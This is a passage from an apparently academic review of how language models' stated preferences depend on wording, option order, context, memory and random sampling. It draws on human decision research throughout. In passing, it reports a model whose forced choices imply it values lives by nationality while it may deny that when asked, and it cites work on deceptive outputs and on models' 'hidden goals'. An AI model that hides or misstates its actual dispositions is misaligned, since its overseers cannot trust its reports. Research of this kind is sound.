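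Noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the tests and the games, because a formula fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others. The models seem to have had fairly steady priorities while playing and different ones while taking the tests. This fits neither a single ranking applied everywhere nor preferences built from scratch for each question. Some of the gap may come from the formula, which has no term for reciprocity. A model that gave little to an uncooperative partner would look selfish, even if it would have been generous to a cooperative one.

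### Evidence for a stable ranking

A different format can also change the strength of a preference without changing its direction. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks from a list of twelve, which ranged from designing a deep-sea creature to writing Holocaust denial. The models either replied freely or filled in a structured form. The same tasks ranked above "do nothing" in both formats, but the size of the ratings differed, for some tasks by more than sampling error would explain. When replying freely, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks. The form required an answer, so it recorded preferences between tasks that the models would otherwise have declined to compare.

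Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, go further and argue that models have coherent values which grow more coherent with scale. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and saving a child from a terminal illness. For most experiments they put each question ten times at a temperature of 1, with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a utility that varies around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², so that

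P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. The largest models also had very few cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained one, compared with 25% for a model that decided every pair by coin toss.

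Mazeika and colleagues tested whether presentation affected the rankings they got from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions.

This is substantial evidence against the idea that models' preferences are just a product of the prompt, but it counts less against the view that preferences are constructed than it might seem. A random triple from such a varied list will usually contain outcomes that are far apart, and a model will prefer saving a child to saving a parrot under almost any wording. The checks also varied only how the question asked for a choice, and never asked for another kind of answer, such as a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals by comparing choices with prices, which can contradict each other even when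 each set is perfectly consistent.

People can construct values that are sensible relative to one another even when the overall level depends on an arbitrary number. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students consider paying a price taken from the last digits of their social security number, then bid for various products. Students with higher digits bid more, but almost all the students valued a cordless keyboard above a trackball.

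Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's forced choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright. They treat the choices as its real values. Someone who thinks that models construct their preferences could reply that the model is answering two different questions, and that there is no special reason to treat the forced choices as its true answer.

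### What averaging over option order removes

The fitted utilities also depend on a correction for option order. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders, which turns the answer for $3,000 into a 50–50 split. They argue that always picking "A" indicates indifference, since utilities fitted after averaging predict the model's choices better.

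A simpler explanation fits these results too. Suppose the content favours option x by an amount v, and the layout adds a push b towards whichever option comes first. Measured in log-odds, these give a probability of choosing x of

- 1 / (1 + e^−(v + b)) when x comes first, and
- 1 / (1 + e^−(v − b)) when x comes second.

When v is large, the model chooses x in both orders, and when v is small, the push determines its choice. Averaging would improve the fit here too, even though the model isn't expressing anything by its choice of letter.

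Averaging also weakens the measured preference. With v = 1 and b = 4, the model chooses x 99% of the time when x is listed first and 5% of the time when it is listed second, for an average of 52%. Without the push it would choose x 73% of the time, so a real but modest preference looks like near indifference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid this by averaging the underlying log-odds instead of the answers, which recovers v exactly if the push is the same in both orders.

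Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. For the seven models whose internal scores they could read, they showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both measures, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal.

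Correcting for order doesn't remove the effect of wording. Buchanan and Foster tried three versions of the prompt with the same figures and estimated how strongly each model avoided risk. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.0002 with a compact table. By their formula, a model with the first value would prefer a portfolio with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10% to one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30%. With either of the other two values, it would prefer the riskier portfolio. The estimate for the much larger Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 with all three prompts.

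### Whether the answers move in the same direction

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether the answers of nine models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, shift in the same direction as people's. They altered opinion poll questions in five ways known to change people's answers, such as reversing the options or removing the middle one. They also misspelt or scrambled words in three ways that don't affect people's answers. No model moved in the human direction on all five alterations, and the misspellings shifted every model's answers significantly. Further training on human feedback tended to make models less sensitive to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to the misspellings.

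Survey researchers also find that people with firm opinions are harder to sway by rewording. Tjuatja and colleagues did not find this in models, which were unlikely to change their answers when their original answers were uncertain. The newer models Buchanan and Foster tested resembled people more in this respect, because position mattered most when the options were close. But almost any influence on a choice has the most effect when the choice is close, so this resemblance is weak evidence that people and models share a cause.

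Later work concentrated on acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several formats. These included a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", a yes-or-no question, and versions asking "Do you agree?" or "Do you disagree?". In English, replacing the labels with yes or no increased answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. For four of the five models, "no" was also more common in the "disagree" version than the second label was in the original choice. Braun concluded that models favour the word "no" whatever it means.

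The apparent shift towards "no" in the published counts could also come from the order of the options. The label that corresponded to "yes" always came first in the original choice, so a bias towards the first option would inflate its count there and make any move to yes-or-no questions look like a shift towards "no". Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions avoids this problem. A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of the two, whatever it thinks of the text, and so says yes 50% of the time overall. GPT-4o said yes 49% of the time, while the other four models did so between 60% and 65% of the time. The higher rates look like human acquiescence, although models that misread "disagree" could produce some of the excess. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards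 no.

Models do share one human bias, the tendency to describe oneself in flattering terms on personality questionnaires. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) found that GPT-4's answers shifted toward flattering self-descriptions by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, which are very large effects. Shuffling and paraphrasing the questions did not remove the bias. People are usually thought to answer this way because they care what others think of them, but training that rewards answers people approve of would be enough to produce the bias in a model.

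Context effects in people and models can look more alike than they are. Adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two, but not the other, makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third option changed the odds between the original two for all twelve models, but their third option was worse than both, so it gave no reason to favour either. Their measure also does not capture the direction of the change.

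### How much carries over without the human explanation

Some causes of models' shifts have no obvious human counterpart. One is misspelling, which changes the sequence of tokens a model receives, whereas a human reader mentally corrects the scrambled word. Another is a bias towards a particular letter or position. People filling in written surveys also tend to favour options near the top of a list, partly because they settle for the first acceptable one. But in close calls, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", and settling early doesn't explain a preference for the last option.

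The size of the effect can differ too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale in half of its survey samples from a small model, Phi-3-mini. Average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while such effects in human surveys are generally modest. Researchers now treat the problem as routine. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can reverse or shuffle options automatically. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave models the rating scale in both orders, though it otherwise kept their wording as close as possible to its human survey.

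Reasoning before choosing does not reliably remove a model's bias towards the first option. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in three and reversed in the fourth. The estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B would pick the first of two equally good options 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it.

None of these experiments can show whether compatibility or prominence, the two human causes, also affects models' answers. Testing that would require having a model both choose between options and price or match them, while the experimenter varies the units. The shopping experiment by Sun and colleagues came closer, and it found little sign of the human pattern.

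Because models' answers, like people's, depend on how a question is asked, anyone measuring a model's preferences should vary the order, wording and type of response, and trust a preference to the extent that it stays the same. This rule applies whatever the reason answers shift. Many preferences do stay the same, especially in larger models and when the options are far apart.

It is harder to infer the cause of such a shift in a model than in a person. If a person's choice flips when the options swap places, we can reasonably conclude that they hardly care which one they get. The same flip in a model shows only that its preference is weaker than the effect of the order, which can be strong.

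Remedies designed for people can also fail with language models. Survey guides advise against yes-or-no questions because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what is asked, and recommend naming both alternatives. In Braun's English data, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 59% of the yes-or-no questions, but when the question named both alternatives, it picked the first one 86% of the time.

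## What carries over from one question to the next

Wording and format affect the answer to the current question. In people, earlier answers also affect later ones, since choosing one thing over another seems to change how much they like both. The same can happen in a language model only if something from the first question carries over to the second, but models often answer each question without any record of the previous one.

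### Rating, choosing and rating again

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate how much they liked eight appliances. Each woman then chose one of two that she had rated almost equally, to keep as payment, and rated all eight again. Her rating of the chosen appliance went up and her rating of the rejected one went down. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread and the procedure the free-choice experiment. Dozens of later versions gave the same result.

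According to both dissonance theory and Bem's self-perception theory, choosing something causes people to favor it more afterward. In dissonance theory, they raise their opinion of what they chose to relieve the discomfort of turning down something good, while in self-perception theory, they infer from their choice that they must like it better.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that the spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone gives a kettle and a lamp the same rating and then takes the lamp. Ratings are noisy, so the most likely explanation is that she liked the lamp a little more all along and her first ratings missed it. Her second ratings will probably reflect that preference better, so she will rate the lamp above the kettle even though choosing it didn't change how much she liked it.

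Egan, Santos and Bloom ran a simpler experiment on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys in 2007. They found three items that a child liked equally, let the child choose between A and B, and then offered the rejected B against C. The children took B only 37% of the time, as if rejecting it had made them like it less, but a slight, fixed ranking of the three items could produce a similar result. Choosing A over B leaves three possible rankings (ABC, ACB and CAB), and B beats C only in the first. Children whose preferences never changed should therefore take B about 33% of the time, rather than 50%.

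Chen and Risen tested their objection with a new kind of control group. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, as in Brehm's experiment, and half chose after it. For those who chose afterwards, the choice could not have affected either ranking, yet the print they went on to choose had already gained 1.75 places on the one they rejected. For those who chose first, the gain was 2.20 places, which was not significantly different. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The gain was 0.94 places for those who chose afterwards and 1.94 for those who chose first, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Much of the effect measured in the free-choice experiment is therefore an artefact, though the second result is compatible with a real effect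 too.

Earlier control groups had not solved the problem, because their members never made the critical choice, so nobody knew which item they would have chosen. Brehm compared such a group only with participants who had chosen the item they rated higher. Chen and Risen analysed their own first experiment the same way and got a significant effect (p = 0.046), which their better control had shown to be spurious.

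They also offered a mathematical theorem. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that it is wrong as stated, though a more limited version holds. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe a case where the spread narrows instead. If people choose between the items they ranked 1st and 15th out of fifteen, almost everyone takes the favourite. The two items are already at the top and bottom of the ranking, so noise can only bring them closer together. The artefact is a danger mainly when the two items start close together, as they do in most free-choice experiments.

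### A participant that cannot change

Chen and Risen had to imagine people with perfectly stable preferences. A language model that answers each question in a fresh context is an actual participant of this kind, so its answers show what the artefact produces on its own.

Suppose a model's ratings of item A average 6 and its ratings of item B average 5, and each rating is equally likely to be 1 below its average, equal to it or 1 above it. The experimenter asks for both ratings and keeps only the cases where they tie. They tie at 5 or 6 in 2 cases out of 9. The model then chooses between the items, picking A 80% of the time, and rates both again afterwards.

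The second ratings still average 6 and 5. In the 80% of cases where the model chose A, the chosen item leads by 1 on average, and in the 20% where it chose B, the chosen item trails by 1. The average lead is

0.8 × (6 − 5) + 0.2 × (5 − 6) = 0.6.

The chosen item had no lead over the rejected one at the first rating because the experimenter kept only pairs with tied ratings. Anyone who takes zero as the baseline will conclude that choosing changed the model's preferences, even though they could not have changed. If the true gap between the items is d and the model picks the better one with probability q, the spurious lead averages (2q − 1)d. It is zero only when the model chooses at random or has no preference between the items.

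Keeping only the ties causes the trouble. If the experimenter had picked A and B in advance and kept every case, the chosen item would have led by 0.6 at the first rating too, and the spread would have been zero. Selinger and Tapp proved that this remedy works in general. Their proof assumes that a participant's two rankings are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That is a strong assumption about a person, but it holds exactly for a model that ranks the same items twice in fresh contexts. They compare their imagined participants to "computer programs spitting out random perturbations of their true rankings".

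The order of the stages makes no difference for such a participant, so the spread should be the same, apart from chance, whether the choice comes before or after the second rating. If a model's spread differed reliably between the two orders, the first explanations to consider would be that the contexts weren't fresh or that the company had updated the model partway through.

This independence is also useful. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured models' confidence in a first answer and then asked again with that answer blanked out. They call this "impossible in human participants", because a person who has given an answer and a confidence rating will remember doing so. (When the models could see their first answer, they changed it much less often.)

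### Whether the human effect needs memory

In people, making a choice does seem to change later preferences, even when the artefact is removed. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had 21 people rate holiday destinations and then choose between pairs of names that supposedly flashed up too briefly to see. The screen actually showed only nonsense symbols, and the experimenters revealed the two destinations after the choice, so existing preferences could not have guided it. People still raised their ratings of the destinations they had "chosen", though they did not lower their ratings of the others. When a computer made the choice, neither rating changed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later pooled the experiments that avoid the artefact and also concluded that choosing changes preferences.

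Both classic theories imply that this effect depends on remembering the choice, since people can't trace their discomfort to a choice they have forgotten or infer a liking from it.

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested this with 12 patients with amnesia and 12 people of similar age without it. Participants ranked fifteen prints, chose between two pairs of them, and ranked the prints again after a distracting task. The chosen prints gained 2.33 places on the rejected ones among the patients and 1.98 among the others. The researchers then asked participants which prints had been in the choice and which of those they had picked. For the prints they recognised correctly, the people without amnesia remembered their choice 91% of the time, and the patients 44% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers concluded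 that a choice can change attitudes automatically, without any memory of making it.

Their experiment has the flaw that Chen and Risen identified nine years later. As Izuma and Murayama pointed out in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, people who choose only after the second rating still show a spread, even though they have no choice to remember during that rating. The patients' spread of 2.33 places could therefore be entirely an artefact. Lieberman and colleagues checked that prints outside the choice kept their places, but this doesn't rule out an artefact, because nobody knows which of those prints a participant would have chosen.

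Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the test with the right control. Participants rated 120 holiday destinations twice and chose between pairs they had rated nearly equally, making half the choices before the second rating and half after it. At the end they said which destinations they had chosen and which they had rejected. Among 20 healthy adults, choosing first produced extra spread only for the pairs they remembered correctly. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014) had found the same in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*. Activity in the left hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory for events, followed this pattern during the second rating.

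Chammat and colleagues then tested 12 patients with a milder form of memory loss. Like Lieberman's patients, these patients showed a large spread after choosing, but it was no larger than the spread for pairs they chose between only after the ratings were done. Choosing had a real effect only for the pairs they remembered. For forgotten pairs, the data were 4.4 times as probable if choosing had no effect as if it had one.

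This is much better evidence than the 2001 study, but it has weaknesses. The patients remembered only 26.8% of their choices, when guessing would have given 25%, so many of their "remembered" pairs were probably lucky guesses. The result still held when Chammat and colleagues counted only the answers participants felt sure about. A harder problem is that experimenters can't randomly assign which choices people remember. Someone might like Greece more because she chose it, forget the choice, and then guess at the end from her liking that she had chosen it. The experimenters would count that choice as remembered.

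Some evidence suggests that the human effect doesn't depend on memory. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of smells, found that people's pleasantness ratings had shifted a week later even for choices they had forgotten, but it lacked Chen and Risen's control. Sharot and other colleagues used that control and found an effect that lasted two and a half years. Chammat and colleagues object that the delay between rating and choosing was short in one condition and very long in the other. The human effect therefore probably depends on memory, though a smaller effect may be possible without it.

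### Remembering a choice and being altered by it

Lieberman and colleagues thought that their patients had forgotten a choice but kept its effect. This makes sense because a brain goes on changing whether or not the person can later recall why. Remembering a choice is therefore separate from being changed by it. Someone can also clearly remember choosing a blue car and like it no better as a result.

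When a model with fixed weights starts a fresh context, an earlier choice has not changed its weights, and the context contains no record of that choice. Comparing such a model to a patient with amnesia is misleading here. Even if Lieberman and colleagues are right about people, their finding gives no reason to expect the effect in a model.

A person who gives consistent answers to related questions in an interview may be trying to match what they said earlier. A model answering each question in a fresh context can't do that, so any consistency must come from its weights and whatever the prompts have in common. In this respect, a model's consistency is cleaner evidence of a standing disposition than a person's. Inconsistency is less informative than it would be in a person, because the model can't have changed its mind between runs.

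### What accumulated context does

Within a single conversation the situation is different, because the earlier questions and answers stay in the context and can affect every later answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much difference accumulated text makes. They define a stated belief as a response y to a question x, drawn from the distribution p(y | x). A belief shift is a change

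from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c),

where ∅ is an empty context and c is the text that has built up. They define shifts in behaviour in the same way, with actions in place of answers, such as which tool the model uses to complete a task. In each experiment they put a question to a model, gave it a task that filled its context, and then put the same question again.

Two of the tasks involved deliberate persuasion about safety queries and moral dilemmas. In one, two models debated from opposite sides. In the other, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince another with a set technique, such as supplying information or appealing to empathy. In the remaining two tasks, which weren't designed to persuade, models either read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched political and historical figures on their own. They answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and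 abortion before and after the reading or research. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion (information) | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
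| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Behaviour changed as well, though not always by the same amount as stated beliefs. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40.0% of its actions and 24.9% of its stated beliefs, while GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its actions and 54.7% of its stated beliefs.

Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than the context. The definition compares two distributions, but the percentages compare individual answers, which vary anyway. A model that says yes 90% of the time will contradict itself 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) when simply asked twice. The main results don't include this baseline, but GPT-5's low figure for research is a partial substitute. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after the research task, so chance probably doesn't explain the 13.5% it changed after reading. For DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the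 reading and research figures are so close that chance could account for most of both.

Another of their measures has the same problem as Brehm's experiment. Models rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and Geng and colleagues counted any movement away from the model's first position as positive, so the noisy first answer determines which direction counts. A model that always answers 40 or 60 with equal chance will average 50 on its second answer, whichever it gave first. It will therefore show an average "shift" of 10 points even if nothing happens between the two answers. GPT-5's shifts of 27 to 36 points are too big to explain this way unless its ratings vary very widely, but the smallest shift, 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B, could easily be noise.

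The direction of the changes is more convincing, because we wouldn't expect random variation to follow the politics of a book. Reading generally moved the models' answers towards the views in the text. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the survey questions. That share rose by 7.2 points after it read conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. These net changes are smaller than the 13.5% of answers that changed, so many of the changes must have cancelled out.

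Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text changed the model's answers. On a smaller set of conservative texts and survey topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers. It still changed between 83% and 90% when they blanked out up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the topic. They suggest that a text's overall framing matters more than the relevant facts in it. But they chose the sentences using an automatic similarity measure that they admit is crude, so some relevant arguments may have remained.

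Some answers hardly change. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) describes a test in which four models received conflicting evidence on 12 health claims. Some models changed their answers much more readily than others, but almost no amount of authority or evidence changed any model's answer on clearly false claims.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has results for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s tested whether people would go along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. In one item of the new test, the correct word was "dread" and the alternative was "anxiety". On its own, the model picked "anxiety" about 1% of the time. The rate was 8 percentage points higher when one other respondent had picked it, 45 points higher with two, and 62 points higher with ten. In another item, the options were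 "planned" and "haphazard". The model never picked "haphazard", either on its own or after ten others had.

These two answers look equally settled in a fresh context, where the model gives them 99% and 100% of the time, but under mild pressure it gave one far less often and the other just as often as before. Giving the same answer almost every time therefore doesn't show that a stated belief is firm. This also matters for Bem's theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour only when their internal cues are weak. A strong cue in a model may be better measured by how well an answer holds up as the context changes than by how often the model gives it in a fresh context.

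These effects all come from other people's or other models' words. They show that carry-over within a context can be large, but they are closer to ordinary persuasion than to Brehm's effect, in which participants' own choices change their preferences.

### Memory in current assistants

Experimenters can ask every question in a fresh context, but people who use a chatbot often don't get one. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes two ChatGPT memory settings, one for details the user has asked it to remember and one that lets it draw on past chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, ChatGPT may also find information about a user in a memory summary, uploaded files and connected apps. A background process called "dreaming" picks out useful details from old conversations. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*,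 OpenAI says factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users in March 2026. According to Syracuse University's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, Claude keeps a running summary of details such as the user's role and preferences, rather than whole conversations. It can also search past chats, and Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* says each search appears in the current chat as a tool call. Users can switch these features off.

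None of this requires changing the weights. The software finds or summarises old text and adds it to the new context, so the model can have a record of an earlier conversation without having been changed by it. A summary of the user's job and tastes may include nothing about what the model chose, in which case neither Bem's theory nor dissonance theory applies, but a search that retrieves the old conversation could supply the choice.

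Research on memory across sessions also focuses on the user. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) uses 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, covering health, politics, personal values and products, to test how well a model tracks a user's changing beliefs. It does not establish whether the model's own answers change over the same sessions.

A private chat may not start from a fresh context either. Since August 2026, users have been able to choose at the start of a temporary chat whether ChatGPT can use saved memories (Zahn, 2026, *ChatGPT: Temporary chat can now use your saved memories*). Even with personalisation off, OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* says that ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that incognito chats aren't saved to Claude's history or memory. That keeps them from affecting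 later chats, but an experimenter also needs to know that earlier chats don't affect them.

Conversations can alter a model without leaving it any record of them if they are used to improve it. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories this way if the user has the relevant setting on, according to *Your Year with ChatGPT*. This is the closest parallel to what Lieberman and colleagues thought had happened to their patients, but it is a distant one because the change appears in a later version of the model, and one person's conversation is unlikely to leave a detectable trace among so many others.

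Brehm's effect could occur in a model within one conversation, or when an assistant can look up its earlier choices. It cannot occur when every question goes to the same version of the model in a separate run with no memory, so any spread that appears there is artefact or chance. To test whether the effect occurs when it is possible, researchers would have to compare choosing before the second rating with choosing after it, as Chen and Risen did.

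Memory can also make a model's preferences look more stable than they are. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. If that user asked ChatGPT in five new chats what its favourite cuisine was, it might say Thai every time. The answers would agree because all five contexts contained the same fact about the user, so they would be poor evidence that the model has a favourite.

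## Random sampling and choices that were never made

Stored memories can make a model's answers agree even when it has no preference of its own. Random sampling can make the same model give conflicting answers to the same question, even when it has a clear preference.

### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose a model says on Monday that it would rather write a poem than tidy a spreadsheet, and on Tuesday, in a fresh context, it says the reverse. This could mean any of the following:

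- The answer distribution changed, because Tuesday's wording or preceding text was different or because the company had updated the model.
- The distribution stayed the same, and sampling happened to draw the less likely answer.
- The model has no settled view. Its probabilities are close to even, or they move so easily with irrelevant details that no single context gives its real answer.

If a colleague contradicted herself, we would probably assume that she had changed her mind or didn't much care. When a model contradicts itself, the answers are often just different random draws from the same distribution, so that is the first thing to check. If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.7, two independent runs have a 42% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

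Sampling can also make an orderly model look irrational. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. The majority ordering is A, B, C, which is perfectly consistent. But someone who asks each question only once may get a cycle:

- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

Together these come to 21%, close to the 25% for pure coin-tossing, so single answers barely distinguish a model with a clear ordering from one with none.

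Repeating each question removes most of these cycles. If q is the chance that each comparison comes out in the expected direction, the chance of a cycle is q(1 − q). Asking each question 11 times and taking the majority answer raises q from 0.7 to 0.92 and cuts the cycles to 7%. With 25 runs they fall to about 2%. Finding out whether a new wording has changed the distribution also requires repetition. A true difference between 70% and 50% reaches two standard errors only with about 46 runs of each wording.

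An experimenter can download an open-weight model and read its probabilities directly. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them a twenty-line equipment log and asked counting questions, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Sampling sometimes produced the false answer even when the model had given the true one a higher probability. Where the false answer could come up at all, about one in five sampled answers was false.

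Those cases were a minority, 123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the rest, the sampling software had discarded the less likely answer before drawing, as many systems do. Answers can therefore be unanimous even when the model's distribution is split, as they can at a temperature of zero.

The distribution of a model's answers can be very stable. *Forty Questions* (2026) tests how well one-word answers on topics such as mammals, desserts and poets identify which of 94 models gave them. The best single question identified the right model at most 15% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Ten questions raised this to about 80%, and 22 questions to at least 96%, on samples not used to select the questions. Any one answer may be arbitrary, but how often a model gives it is characteristic of that model. This doesn't mean that the model has an opinion about desserts, since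 a habit of naming tiramisu can be just as stable.

### Noise in people and in models

People's choices vary too, and psychologists have modelled the variation since Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. In what economists call a random-utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random amount that differs from one occasion to the next, and the person takes whichever option comes out higher. With a common assumption about the random part, the probability of choosing A over B is

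P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B)),

where v_A and v_B are the fixed values. A gap of 0.85 gives a probability of 0.7. This is also the formula that turns a language model's scores for two tokens into probabilities at a temperature of 1, so the same mathematics describes both kinds of choice. (The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices come from a close relative of it.)

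In a person, the random part stands for everything the experimenter cannot see, such as mood, attention and whatever came to mind, whereas all the randomness in a model's single-word answer comes from sampling.

An experimenter also can't return a person to the state they were in before the first question. Even if the person forgets their first answer, they will have changed in other ways. If the experimenter asks a hundred people instead and 70% choose A, the result doesn't show whether each person would choose A 70% of the time or 70% of them would always choose it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's test for careless slips therefore needed assumptions about the whole group.

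Models are better experimental subjects than people in one respect, because a model with fixed weights can start from the same state any number of times. Suppose we ask a model to choose between the safe bet and the long shot 100 times, and to price both bets another 100 times. If it chooses the safe bet 70% of the time and prices it higher 70% of the time, 42% of randomly paired answers will contradict each other, half of them in each direction. Yet there is no preference reversal, because both methods favour the safe bet.

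It is tempting to read a model that says yes 70% of the time as being 70% sure. Smolin and Wilder show why this is a mistake. Their statistical model allows each decision to depend noisily on a single degree of belief, z:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

Suppose a is zero and the model's degree of belief is 0.6. The model acts on that belief 60% of the time if b is 1 and 98% of the time if b is 10, although it is equally confident in both cases. Weaker models behaved more like the case where b is 1, while stronger ones came closer to a sharp threshold, acting whenever the belief exceeded it. A capable model can therefore give the same answer in nearly every run while being only slightly more confident in it than in the alternative. Smolin and Wilder found that asking for a probability in words or numbers was a relatively good way to measure the belief, especially in the most capable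 models.

### The secret number

In the cases so far, the model has always had a distribution to draw from. A question about something the model supposedly decided earlier is harder to interpret.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a version of twenty questions. Each model received ten numbers or ten things, secretly selected one, and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate context and asked which target the model had selected, so that asking didn't affect the game. The target GPT-4o named changed on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% of turns in the game with things, and it changed at least once in every game. The researchers concluded that models' hidden goals drift.

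Sampling doesn't explain these changes, because Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. The answer distribution must have changed as the conversation grew. But if a model never selected anything, its answer to "which did you select?" can change without any change in what it selected.

Shkolnikov tested this possibility in a preregistered experiment with the same Gemma and Qwen models. He listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

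The models could not have made different secret choices in different runs. The text up to and including the word "DONE" was identical in every run, so with fixed weights the model's internal state at that point was identical too. If a model later answers 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference arose when the software sampled the final answer. Two people who both say "done" can have made different choices, because their brains can differ even when their words are the same.

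Shkolnikov tested whether the models were just bad at keeping a secret choice, and found that they kept one reliably once it was in the context. When he added a sentence stating that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When he asked for the number listed under the chosen option, both models got it right in all 160 cases. The drift that Luo and colleagues reported also fell to almost nothing. In another condition, he let sampling pick an option and put it into the conversation, and about 99% of later answers matched it.

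After sampling had picked an option, the models also gave reasons for it, though a different draw would have led them to explain another option.

Identical transcripts rule out hidden choices that differ between runs, but a model could still settle on the same option every time it reads the prompt. This is possible in principle, because researchers can sometimes predict a model's answer from its internal activations before it writes any reasoning. However, a shared choice should make the later answers cluster on one option, and the answers in Shkolnikov's experiment were spread out. A model that wrote its own acknowledgement could also link its choice to the wording, using "Done!" for one number and "Ready" for another. In Shkolnikov's experiment, software wrote the acknowledgement, which ruled this out.

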